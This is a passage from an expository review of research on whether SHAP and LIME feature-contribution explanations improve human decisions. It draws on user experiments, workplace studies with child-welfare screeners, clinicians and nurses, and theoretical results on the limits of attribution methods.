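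The drop from 4.60 to 3.95 in the supervised group is better evidence for an illusion than a drop after a bad test result, which is hardly surprising. It came after people had tried to put their understanding into words but before anyone had marked it. The online group showed no significant drop at that point. They had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten in the supervised group, and may not have thought hard enough about what they wrote to notice the gaps.

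Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments show how the misunderstandings arose. They generalized from a few loans. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, missing that gender had also affected those predictions. Some assumed that a feature always pushed the prediction steadily in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. The contributions correctly described each loan, but the same fact could have a different effect on another. A fraud analyst who has seen "new account, +0.10" many times could easily start to treat it as a fixed penalty.

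The test was a proxy task, though, and someone could do badly on it and still judge a single loan well.

### Reading in information that is missing

Users can also read something into an explanation that it doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease. One was a bar chart of feature importance, which showed how much the model relied on each medical measurement overall, but not whether a high value raised or lowered the risk.

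For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, such as which measurement mattered most. The other was about something it left out. For the bar chart, one such statement was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, and the correct answer was "impossible to infer".

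With the bar chart, 68% of people correctly judged the statement about what it showed, significantly more than with counterfactual explanations or the model's full structure. On the statement about what was missing, people did best with counterfactual explanations, at 39% correct, and significantly worse with the bar chart. Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

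The test could exaggerate how often people misread such charts. Most adults have heard that a high body mass index is unhealthy, so some participants may have answered from general knowledge and assumed that the model agreed. Participants may also have disliked saying that they couldn't answer. They chose that option for fewer than a quarter of the statements, although it was correct for half of them.

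This mistake is less likely with the fraud analyst's list, because the plus and minus signs show the direction of each contribution. But she might fill other gaps in the list with her own assumptions. For example, the list doesn't show how the score would change if the card country matched, and she could wrongly assume it would fall by exactly 0.18.

### The CoAX model of users' reasoning

Researchers usually infer misreadings from wrong answers. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to model the reasoning behind those answers. They first had 20 university students think aloud while guessing what an AI would predict from five features, such as the alcohol and acidity of a wine. The students saw two of three displays: no explanation, signed feature contributions, or unsigned importance scores. The unsigned scores applied to the individual case, unlike Xuan's bar chart, and showed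 only the features that supported the prediction.

The researchers identified four main strategies:

- Pick a few features that generally seem to separate the two labels and compare their values with earlier cases. This makes no use of the explanation.
- Do the same with the features that have the highest scores in the current case.
- Add up the contributions towards each label and choose the larger total. With unsigned scores, the person has to remember or guess each direction.
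- Look for patterns in the importance scores and ignore the features' actual values. One student thought a wine was type 1 if its "vinegar taint" was more important than its alcohol.

CoAX turns each strategy into a small program. The strategies that rely on earlier cases use a standard theory of memory, in which a remembered case has more influence if it is recent and similar to the current one:

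influence = e^(−αd) × t^(−0.5)

Here d is the distance between the two cases on the features being compared, t is the time since the person saw the earlier case, and α controls how quickly influence falls with distance. The program excludes cases that are too old to remember. The probability of choosing a label is the combined influence of the remembered cases with that label, divided by the combined influence of all remembered cases.

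Suppose a person remembers two wines. The type 1 wine has a similarity term e^(−αd) of 0.4. The type 2 wine is more similar, at 0.9, but the person saw it four times as long ago, which halves its influence relative to the first. The influences are therefore 0.4 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the program would choose type 1 with a probability of 0.4 / 0.85, or 47%. For the adding-up strategy, the program instead converts the total of the contributions into a probability, so a total that strongly favors one label makes that label very likely.

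Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected answers from 335 people on Prolific, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. For each session, they found the strategy and settings that best matched the person's answers. With signed contributions on the screen, the best match was always adding them up, except for people who seemed to be guessing. With unsigned scores, the best match was adding up in 37–39% of sessions, depending on the dataset, comparing the highest-scoring features in 18–37%, ignoring the explanation in 22–35%, and the mistaken strategy of looking only at the scores in 3–7%.

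That last figure is a rare estimate of how many people ignore an explanation they are shown, but it is indirect. Two strategies can produce the same answers on many of the 18 cases in a session, and a person can switch between them.

CoAX reproduces group-level results very well, with a correlation of 0.988 across conditions between the accuracy of its simulated participants and that of real people. But the researchers had fitted the simulated participants' strategies and settings to those same people, so this doesn't show that CoAX could have predicted the results.

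Its match with individual answers is more modest. The published fit scores can be converted into the typical probability that a model gave to the answer a person actually chose, where a coin toss would score 50%:

| Display | CoAX | Best of three standard machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 56% |
| Unsigned scores | 68% | 55% |
| Signed contributions | 73% | 65% |

CoAX scores best in every row, but it has more adjustable settings, so it can fit any set of answers more easily. The researchers therefore report a second measure that penalises extra settings, where lower is better. On this measure, CoAX is still narrowly the best without an explanation and with unsigned scores. With signed contributions it scores 25.7, worse than two of the standard models (21.3 and 22.3), although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best.

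Guessing the AI's output is also a proxy task, and signed contributions make it especially easy. People can largely work out the output by adding up the contributions, so they can do well without knowing whether the model weighs the features sensibly. The fraud analyst can already see the score, and adding up the list would only give her the same number.

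## Interviews and workplace studies

In most experiments, researchers choose the explanation and then measure what people do with it. Researchers who interview people about their jobs or watch them work can find out what those people want to know. Such studies provide weak evidence on whether an explanation improves decisions, but they help explain why a professional might look at a list of feature contributions and then go back to the case file.

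### Sibyl and the child welfare screeners

When someone in the United States reports suspected child abuse, screeners decide whether to investigate. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with this decision. The model uses 461 features, such as the parents' ages and earlier reports about the family. It predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years and gives the risk as a score from 1 to 20.

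The researchers first watched teams work without the model. A team spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it listing facts that raised or lowered the risk to the child and weighing them against each other. Three teams then reviewed seven to nine past cases each with the score added, and four problems came up:

- **Trust.** Teams tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own view. Asked whether a low score had made them reconsider, one team said no, it had only surprised them.
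- **Disagreement.** Teams had no good way to find out why the model disagreed with them. One went back through the family's history looking for whatever had pushed the score up.
- **Meaning.** Screeners weren't sure how to use a prediction about removal within two years when they had to decide whether to investigate now.
- **Ethics.** They worried that people would look at the number and stop thinking critically.

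Zytek told MIT News that being handed a number from one to 20 and told to work with it "can be a bit challenging". Her team designed five interfaces to go with the score and showed them to the screeners:

| Interface | What it showed | Screeners' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Case details | SHAP contributions to this child's score | Attracted the most interest |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some features were different | Easy to mistake for advice or for cause and effect |
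| Similar cases | What happened to past children with similar features | Might encourage bias |
| Factor importance | How much the model relied on each feature overall | Too much to read during a decision, but useful for training |
| Factor distributions | Features and outcomes of past children with the same score | Too much to read during a decision, but useful for training |

The researchers dropped the interface that showed similar cases and tested the other four with 13 screeners. After each case, the screeners marked which interfaces had helped. They marked the contributions in 91.8% of 73 case reviews, the factor distributions in 20.5%, the sandbox in 16.4%, and factor importance in none.

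Contributions probably did best because the teams already discuss risk and protection, and a table of facts that raise or lower this child's risk fits into that discussion. A team can also read the table in the minute or two it has. The sandbox is useful only to someone with a particular "what if" question, and factor importance isn't specific to the child being discussed. Contributions also had an advantage in the test because they were the default view.

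Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the screeners' decisions improved. They had paired real written reports with artificial feature data, so there were no true outcomes to check the decisions against, and no group saw the score alone. Another reason for caution is that the screeners said the score had affected their decision "a lot" or "a great deal" in only 15.6% of reviews. They evidently found the explanation helpful in many cases where the score made little difference to them, though an explanation can help in other ways, such as by pointing to an overlooked fact in the file.

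Explanations could in principle also let users correct errors in a model's logic, but Zytek and colleagues saw no sign of this. Screeners who doubted a score tended to discount it altogether.

### A risk score in daily use

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied a similar score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had used since 2016. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers see a number from 1 to 20, or a message about mandatory screening, with no explanation. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who doesn't want to investigate must go through an override process.

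The county had told the workers little about how the score worked, for fear that they would adjust the inputs to get the result they wanted. The workers clearly wanted an explanation anyway. They bet on what a family's score would be, discussed surprising scores across the office, and tried changing the inputs to see what happened.

Screeners overruled the score mainly because of facts it didn't include. One high score seemed to come from including a child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative. Repeated reports can raise a family's score, but screeners sometimes knew that two separated parents were simply reporting each other.

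An earlier statistical study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers in this office were good at catching erroneous scores without any explanations. Kawakami and colleagues' observations suggest that they did this by checking the score against what they knew about the family. A list of contributions might still have made this easier. A screener who saw that the father accounted for most of a high score would know she could discount it, instead of having to guess.

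*Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) collected reactions to sketches of possible new features from 12 workers in the same office, though not everyone saw every sketch. Six of eight liked a sketch that listed the factors behind a score next to factors the model couldn't consider. Six of seven saw at least some use in a prompt about factors they might have missed. They also wanted to know how much weight each factor had, which is what a feature-contribution explanation provides.

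But they also wanted to see the facts behind each factor. One sketch showed that this was the mother's fourth referral, and a screener immediately asked what was in the report, because all four could be about the same harmless incident. A contribution of +2 for "four referrals" would not have answered her question.

All eight workers who were asked also wanted to remove people or facts from the calculation and see the new score, which contributions alone can't show. The Colorado screeners had a similar feature in the sandbox but found it helpful in only about one review in six. The two tools weren't identical, and the Colorado cases used artificial data, which gave screeners less reason to experiment. Even so, people may ask for a feature they would seldom use with ten minutes per case.

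Some of the workers' difficulties had little to do with explanations. All five who were asked agreed that the model predicted a different kind of risk from the one they were judging. They wanted to know whether a child was in danger over the coming days or months, while the model predicted removal within two years. Even a perfect explanation of that prediction would not answer their question. Workers also felt pressure from their employer not to disagree with the score too often.

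### Heart specialists and SHAP charts

More recent interviews also found that clinicians liked SHAP and that many needed help to read it. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned system that would warn of decompensation, an acute worsening of heart failure. The participants all considered the same patient, whose risk a model had predicted from seven blood measurements, and compared a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual explanations, and an anchor based on two of the measurements.

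Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which gave a quick overview, and ten said the chart matched their clinical judgement. One cardiologist would also have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be the most important measurement.

Seven participants, however, were not entirely sure what the chart's values meant. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Haas and colleagues say that a brief explanation resolved the confusion, but they didn't test whether people could then read the chart correctly. Six participants misread the counterfactual table more seriously, taking its three separate scenarios for a sequence over time.

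The clinicians also wanted information that the chart left out. A nurse asked for normal ranges. One cardiologist said that for several measurements the trend matters more than a single value. Another said they would phone a patient at once if the patient's risk had risen tenfold, but could do little with a figure of 83% on its own.

When the interviewers asked what the SHAP chart conveyed about the prediction's reliability, nine participants answered favourably, although the chart did not show how often the model was right. A clinician can check whether the reasons look plausible, but a wrong prediction can also come with plausible reasons. The participants had no chance to discover this, because they saw only one patient and did not have to make a treatment decision. Two senior cardiologists had also checked beforehand that the case and its explanations made clinical sense.

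### Explanations that disagree

The merchant's fraud experiments showed that SHAP and LIME can list quite different features for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) examined how clinicians react to these disagreements. In interviews between February and July 2024, seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units looked at alerts from a model that predicts when a hospital patient will deteriorate. Each alert came with two explanations from different methods, each listing three factors.

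For one patient, only one of the two methods listed the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's existing alarm. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently. This mostly didn't trouble the clinicians, who said that they would examine the patient either way and that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six said that an accurate prediction mattered more to their trust than an accurate explanation. Three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse people, and a senior doctor said that information out of context could reduce their own certainty.

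Their tolerance makes sense for an alert, because the next step is to go to the bedside, where the clinician can find out what is wrong. It also implies that the explanation has little influence on that first step. The fraud analyst, however, has to decide mostly from what is on her screen, so a misleading list could send her to check the wrong thing, and she has no equivalent of a bedside examination to reveal the mistake.

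Rahman and colleagues chose only cases in which the prediction was correct. They conclude that clinicians may accept some disagreement as long as the prediction is accurate, but a clinician who receives an alert doesn't yet know whether the prediction is accurate. Conflicting explanations might give clinicians a useful reason to doubt a wrong prediction, but the interviews couldn't test that.

### Nurses who viewed SHAP explanations

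The studies above asked people about sketches, prototypes or a bare score. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people opened SHAP explanations in a working system. A hospital in Taiwan replaced manual shift planning with an AI system for the second half of 2023. The 156 participating nurses could each see SHAP explanations related to their own shifts, and 82 of them (52.6%) did so at least once in each scheduling cycle. Nurses who viewed the explanations more often tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46.

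A nurse who opened an explanation did not necessarily understand it. All the nurses had an hour of training that covered SHAP, but Shia and colleagues never tested whether they could interpret the values, as they acknowledge. The nurses' own reports are hard to rely on. In a survey, 122 of the 156 said that SHAP explanations had helped them understand their shifts, and at least 40 of these were not regular viewers. Some may have looked once or twice or been shown the explanations by a manager, while others may have been expressing general approval of the system.

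The correlation doesn't show that explanations made nurses more satisfied either. A correlation of 0.46 means that differences in viewing account statistically for about 21% of the variation in satisfaction (0.46² ≈ 0.21), not that viewing caused it. Shia and colleagues point out that satisfied nurses may be more inclined to look at the explanations. Comfort with new software might also lead nurses both to open the explanations and to like the system. The correlation could even understate a benefit, if unhappy nurses opened explanations to find out why they had been given a bad shift.

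Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 after the change, but the rise can't be attributed to the explanations. The system also met more of the nurses' shift requests and shared night and weekend work more evenly between new and experienced staff. Testing the effect of the explanations would require some nurses to use the same system without SHAP.

The explanations also covered only part of what a nurse would want to know. SHAP explained a model's prediction of how much work she could take on, but a separate program then built the schedule around staffing rules and everyone's preferences. If she got a night shift because nobody else with the right skills was free, she couldn't learn that from the SHAP explanation.

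These nurses were receiving decisions rather than making them with a model's help, much like the customer whose payment the fraud analyst refuses. The interviews are somewhat encouraging about explanations for people in this position. Managers said that complaints about unfair schedules had fallen and that they could answer a complaint by showing the SHAP explanation. This could be a benefit even if no schedule improved, although fairer schedules would also have reduced complaints.

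### What users ask for

Although these people do very different jobs, their requests have much in common.

Users want **familiar terms**. The Colorado screeners talk about risk factors and protective factors, so Zytek and colleagues used those labels instead of "positive" and "negative" contributions, since a "positive" contribution would have meant higher risk. They replaced entries such as "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". They also merged overlapping features, because the model used a child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, and the separate contributions could look contradictory. Some features remain confusing even with better wording. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the risk score and couldn't imagine how that protected a child.

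They want **reference values**. A SHAP chart's baseline is typically the model's average output, which is easy to mistake for a medical reference point. In the German heart data, 95 of the 173 records came from patients who were decompensating, so a measurement that contributes almost nothing could be typical of the patients in the data and still be far from healthy. Printing the normal range next to each value would guard against this mistake. Similarly, the fraud analyst could judge "new account, +0.10" more easily if she knew what share of honest customers have new accounts.

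Users want **facts the model lacks**. Nine of the 14 critical-care experts asked for information such as the patient's history and other illnesses, and the Allegheny workers wanted details of the allegations. A feature-contribution explanation can't supply these facts, because it only divides a prediction among the model's inputs. An interface could display them alongside the contributions or remind people what the model leaves out. But a standard reminder probably wouldn't have mentioned that a particular father was in jail, so the screener would still have to know that herself.

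They want **a link to possible actions**, which is the hardest request to meet safely. Ten of the critical-care experts preferred information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, to routine facts such as how long the patient had been in hospital. Colorado screeners asked what could be changed to reduce a child's risk, but their model had learned which facts are associated with removal, not what causes it. The cardiologists saw the same danger in counterfactual explanations. One warned that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give an inappropriate transfusion, and noted that another scenario included a sodium level "incompatible with life". SHAP charts can lead to similar conclusions. Another cardiologist said they would use the chart when choosing drug doses and looking into problems such as anaemia. The chart can reasonably serve as a clue to look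 for anaemia, but the size of a bar doesn't show how much a treatment would help.

Meeting these requests would probably make explanations easier to use. Whether it would improve decisions is a separate question, which needs experiments.

### Why people praise explanations that do not improve decisions

People often like an explanation because it agrees with them. One of the most common reasons the Colorado screeners gave for trusting a prediction was that the score matched their intuition. The cardiologists praised the SHAP chart for emphasising the marker they expected. Suppose the fraud analyst reviews 100 payments, and on 90 of them the list matches what she already thought. She might call it helpful on all 90 because it reassured her, but she would have made the same decisions without it. It can improve her decisions only on the other 10, and only if she changes her mind in the right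 direction more often than in the wrong one. Reassurance can also be misplaced, as when the merchant's analysts felt surest of their decisions with the explanation that had the worst financial results.

Someone who rates an explanation as helpful may be accurately describing a benefit other than better decisions, such as a quicker discussion or a decision that is easier to defend to a colleague. Researchers make a mistake only if they treat the rating as evidence that decisions improved.

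Even a user who tries to judge how an explanation affects her decisions has little evidence, because she can't see what she would have decided without it. She also may not learn the right answer for a long time, if ever. The child welfare models, for example, predict removal over two years, and the screener's own decision to investigate can affect whether a removal happens.

Finally, the interviews may encourage praise. Most people offered a number with or without reasons will ask for the reasons, since having them available has no downside in an interview. The Colorado screeners had helped to design the tool they were rating, and one of the two people interviewing the German clinicians had worked on the prototype. These conditions could explain the high ratings more easily than the complaints about missing context and unclear values, so the complaints are probably more reliable.

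## Theoretical reasons why contribution values may not help

The professionals in these interviews often wanted something that a list of contributions doesn't contain. Researchers have also argued on more general grounds that such a list may not help even a user who reads it carefully. Their arguments concern what the numbers mean and what a person needs to decide well.

### What would change the prediction

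Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant with an income of at least 30,000 and ignores everything else. It outputs 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Sixty per cent of applicants earn enough, so the average output is 0.6. Since income is the only feature the model uses, income's contribution equals the difference between an applicant's output and that average.

| Income | Output | Contribution of income | Output if income fell by 2,000 |
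|---|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | 1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 90,000 | 1 | +0.4 | 1 |

A model might approve two loan applicants, one with an income of 31,000 and the other with 90,000, and give income the same contribution in both decisions. If a fall of 2,000 would reverse only the first decision, a loan officer might want to check the payslips behind the 31,000, while a small error in the 90,000 wouldn't matter. The contributions can't help her choose which income to check, because they are measured against the average applicant and not the nearest applicant the model would refuse.

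The sign of a contribution can also mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so their x contributes +2. Knowing that their x is above average and that it helped them, they may try to raise it further. But the score peaks at x = 1, so any change would lower it.

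In models that multiply features, the size of a contribution also does not show how much the output would change if the feature changed. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, Shapley's rule splits the output equally between them. With values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would increase it by only 1%.

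*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these problems extend beyond isolated cases. Its main theorem covers any method that, like SHAP, satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a set of baseline cases. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the same contribution as it would in a model containing only its own effect. The theorem considers a user who wants to know how the model's output would change if one feature changed slightly, and who has only the contributions for the case being explained.

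The proof relies on the baseline, which includes cases far from the one in question. Suppose the bank's model also starts refusing the 10% of applicants who report incomes above 200,000, on the assumption that these are typing errors. The average output falls to 0.5, so an income of 31,000 now contributes +0.5, even though nothing has changed for anyone who earns about that much. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the model can be flexible enough, any behaviour near the case is compatible with any contribution. For example, income could have the same contribution in two models even if, near the case, the output rises with income in one and falls in the other.

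The theorem puts the consequence in the language of statistical tests:

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

A user might have a rule for telling from the contributions whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. If the rule is right at least 70% of the time for every model whose output rises, there is some model whose output falls for which it is right at most 30% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the contributions and answering "rising" at random 70% of the time.

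This is a worst case, and contributions may be much more informative for the model a user actually has. For a linear model, they do reveal how changing a feature would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used contributions to guess whether the output was sensitive to a feature, and whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, which uses only inputs near the case being explained, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images.

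They recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to reliably detect whether small changes matter. A computer can easily do that for most models.

Missing information of this kind probably does not explain why lists of contributions so often fail to improve decisions, though. In the apartment experiments, the model was linear and participants saw its coefficients, so they could work out exactly what an extra bathroom would add. They became better at predicting the model's output but worse at correcting its mistakes. The fraud analyst has more information than the user in the theorem, because she also sees the values, the score and hundreds of other payments a week. She rarely needs to know what would happen if an account were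 older. The argument about missing information applies more strongly to the customer she refuses, and to anyone who suspects that one of the inputs is wrong.

### What the model used and what is true of the world

Suppose the merchant keeps the age of each customer's account in two databases, which always agree. One fraud model reads only the first database. Another reads both and averages them, but is otherwise the same. The two models give every real payment the same score. For a payment from a new account, SHAP could nevertheless give these contributions:

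| Model | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the first database | +0.10 | 0 |
| Averages both databases | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The software produces these results when it fills in an unknown feature with values from other payments, as if the features were independent. In the second model, learning the age from one database then moves the score only halfway, because the other half of the average still comes from typical accounts. Each database gets +0.05, whichever is learned first.

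The evidence that this payment is fraudulent is the same in both rows, so the lists differ only because of how someone built the model.

The software could instead infer the unknown age from the known one. Both models would then get +0.05 for each database, because learning either age reveals the other. That removes the disagreement, but the first model's list now shows a contribution from a database the model never reads. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22.

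Treating features as independent means running the model on impossible cases, such as an account that is two days old in one database and ten years old in the other. The model was not trained on such cases, but its outputs for them affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

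Inferring unknown features from known ones has a different drawback, which is that the contributions depend on how many copies of a feature are on the list. In the example used earlier to introduce Shapley's rule, A's contribution was 0.20 and B's was 0.15. Add an exact copy of B, and the averages over all orders become:

- A: ⅓ × 0.10 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.233
- B: ⅓ × 0.05 + ⅙ × 0.25 = 0.058
- Copy of B: 0.058

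A's value rises because A now joins after B or B's copy in two thirds of the orders, which is when it adds the most. B and its copy together get only 0.117, although the predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures if only one counted a sensitive feature and its perfect stand-in separately.

Even a contribution of zero is ambiguous. *Null importance* (2026) shows that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on how the method treats unknown features. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature relevant to a prediction, and can be larger for an irrelevant feature than for a relevant one.

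Contribution values describe what the model does, not what causes fraud or illness, and people often confuse the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists examples from published papers, such as the claim that a feature with a larger contribution is more important to the phenomenon itself. Such claims need a separate causal model to support them.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which eating a carbohydrate-rich breakfast counts against a diagnosis of diabetes. This is probably because breakfast changes what another feature implies about diabetes. For instance, if the model also uses a blood sugar reading, a recent meal could explain a high reading without diabetes. The negative contribution correctly describes a sensible model, but a patient would be wrong to take it as dietary advice. Readers can't tell this from the number unless they already know something about food and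 diabetes.

People seem to treat contributions as information about the world. In the investment game, participants who had seen LIME's bars kept giving more weight to competitiveness after they no longer had the model. One of the German cardiologists said they would use a SHAP chart when choosing drug doses.

Mistaking a contribution for a cause matters more for some decisions than for others. The fraud analyst only needs to predict whether a payment is fraudulent, so she can rely on fraud being more common among new accounts without knowing whether newness causes it. A doctor choosing a treatment, or a social worker asking how to make a child safer, needs to know about causes, and a contribution can point them towards an action that is useless or harmful.

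### No new information about the case

The duplicate databases show that two lists can differ without any difference in the evidence about the payment. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general result. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how every combination of features, prediction and explanation relates to the true outcome, and who always chooses the best action. If R is the average quality of this reasoner's decisions, X the features, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, then

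R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The reason is simple. Suppose that 30% of all payments with exactly the same features as this one turn out to be fraudulent. The model gives all of them the same score and, because the software calculates the list from the features and the score, they all have the same list too. Knowing what is on the list therefore doesn't narrow the group down, and the risk is still 30%. (LIME's lists vary a little at random, but random variation tells her nothing about fraud.)

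The argument is valid, but it can't by itself explain why explanations fail, because it applies equally to predictions. Guo and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who sees all the model's inputs gains nothing from its prediction either. Yet in many experiments, people who saw the same facts as the model made much better decisions once they saw its prediction, so they evidently hadn't extracted everything from those facts. To help, a list of contributions must therefore make up for some limit on what the person knows or can work out.

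One way the list may help is by **saving effort**. Guo and colleagues describe a person who reads the case imperfectly, as the analyst does if she misses an odd delivery address. The list may give her the same information with less effort. They also describe a person who understands the evidence but doesn't reliably act on it. She might check whether the model's reasons match her own, estimate the chance p that the model is right, and give its answer a weight of p and her own answer a weight of 1 − p. She can judge the model's reasons only if she already knows something about which features go with fraud, and many participants in online experiments may have little or no such knowledge.

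Explanations might also help by revealing how the model behaves. The ideal reasoner already knows how the model's output relates to the truth, but a new user doesn't. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants without explanations expected an AI to classify images correctly in 73% of trials, apparently because they found the task easy themselves. Explanations helped participants anticipate the AI's mistakes but made them slightly worse at anticipating its correct answers. In this proxy task, people could see the right answer, so the experiment shows that explanations can reveal a model's faults but not that they help people who are unsure.

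**Pointing to unseen data** is the clearest exception, because the proof assumes that the person sees all the data the explanation uses. The Colorado screeners, for example, didn't have time to read all the features their model used. If the explanation lists a report from four years ago that nobody had opened, they learn something new.

The Siemens heatmaps also fit the theory, since they saved hurried workers a search that an inspector with unlimited time could have done unaided.

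Guo and colleagues use the theory to check in advance whether an explanation could improve people's decisions. They first estimate how much better the ideal reasoner would do by using the features than by always taking the same action. They then estimate how much of that improvement people already achieve without the explanation. An experiment can then measure how much of the remaining improvement people achieve when they see the explanation.

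They applied this to two published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. In the other, Gagan Bansal and colleagues' experiment on the sentiment of reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own answers didn't already reflect. The changes in accuracy were as one would expect:

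| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | LIME highlighting | +10 |
| Fake reviews | Similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake reviews | Random highlighting | +7 |
| Sentiment | Four kinds | −2 to +1 |

The result for random highlighting fits the theory poorly. Its interval (3 to 10) overlaps with that for LIME (7 to 13), so much of the improvement may not have depended on what was highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. Guo and colleagues also analysed both experiments after the results were known, which is a weaker test of the theory than predicting the result of a new experiment.

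Designers could instead aim to draw attention to information the model uses but people tend to neglect, as *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an early success with a related idea. People gained more from SHAP when they also saw how each feature affected how much the model could add to their own judgement.

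### No way to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. In the paper's maze example, an AI claims that there is a way through, and a person who doubts it would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Even an AI that is often wrong can then be useful, because people can discard its mistakes and solve only those mazes themselves.

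Whether an explanation helps depends as much on the task as on the type of explanation. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit proves little, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each. Highlighted text can also be useful for one question and not for another. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted "Ulm" in a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might highlight praise for the special effects and the theme, even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible.

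Contributions usually resemble the film review, and Fok and Weld identify two problems. A model can be wrong for plausible reasons, and the list then wrongly reassures the analyst. It can also be right for bad reasons, which leads her to reject good advice. Even if she avoids the second mistake, she still has to work out the answer herself, so the list saves her no time.

For some decisions, no one can verify the right answer at the time. Two loan applicants can have identical records, yet one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld point out that if a bank followed the same model advice on both, the usual definition would class only one of those decisions as overreliance. They prefer to ask whether people follow whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the model's.

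Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not outperform both, and in the remaining three it did, but it performed just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. Four of the five successes used written reasons and the fifth used paths through mazes, so the explanations that allowed verification also differed from ordinary feature contributions in other ways.

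Fok and Weld's classification is also open to dispute. They count the ingredient lists for photographs of meals as impossible to verify, although anyone could check whether a photograph showed avocado. Explanations seemed to help in that experiment, but Fok and Weld record a failure because their standard is synergy and people still fell just short of the AI's own accuracy. An explanation can miss that standard and still help people make better decisions than they would with the prediction alone.

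Guo and colleagues object to the theory itself, arguing that an explanation that reveals nothing about the answer may still help if it steers people to use what they know. A warning that the model is unreliable, for example, doesn't verify any particular answer but could make a doctor rely more on her own examination. Fok and Weld allow for partial verification, and suggest that showing 90% of the path through a maze would be enough to help. But if "verification" includes anything that makes a judgement easier, no evidence could disprove the theory. The theory is more informative if it claims only that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem.

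The idea that explanations help when they let people check a prediction accounts for several results with highlighting. Highlighting a suspicious spot on a circuit board let workers see whether a component was missing, but highlighting wrinkles on a face didn't let anyone check the person's age.

### Features that are not the user's concepts

A list of feature contributions can be correct and still mean little to a reader who doesn't understand the features. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work in five fields, including the child welfare project in Colorado, and reports that confusion about the features was a major obstacle in all of them. In the child welfare project, the features caused more confusion and distrust than the model or the type of explanation did.

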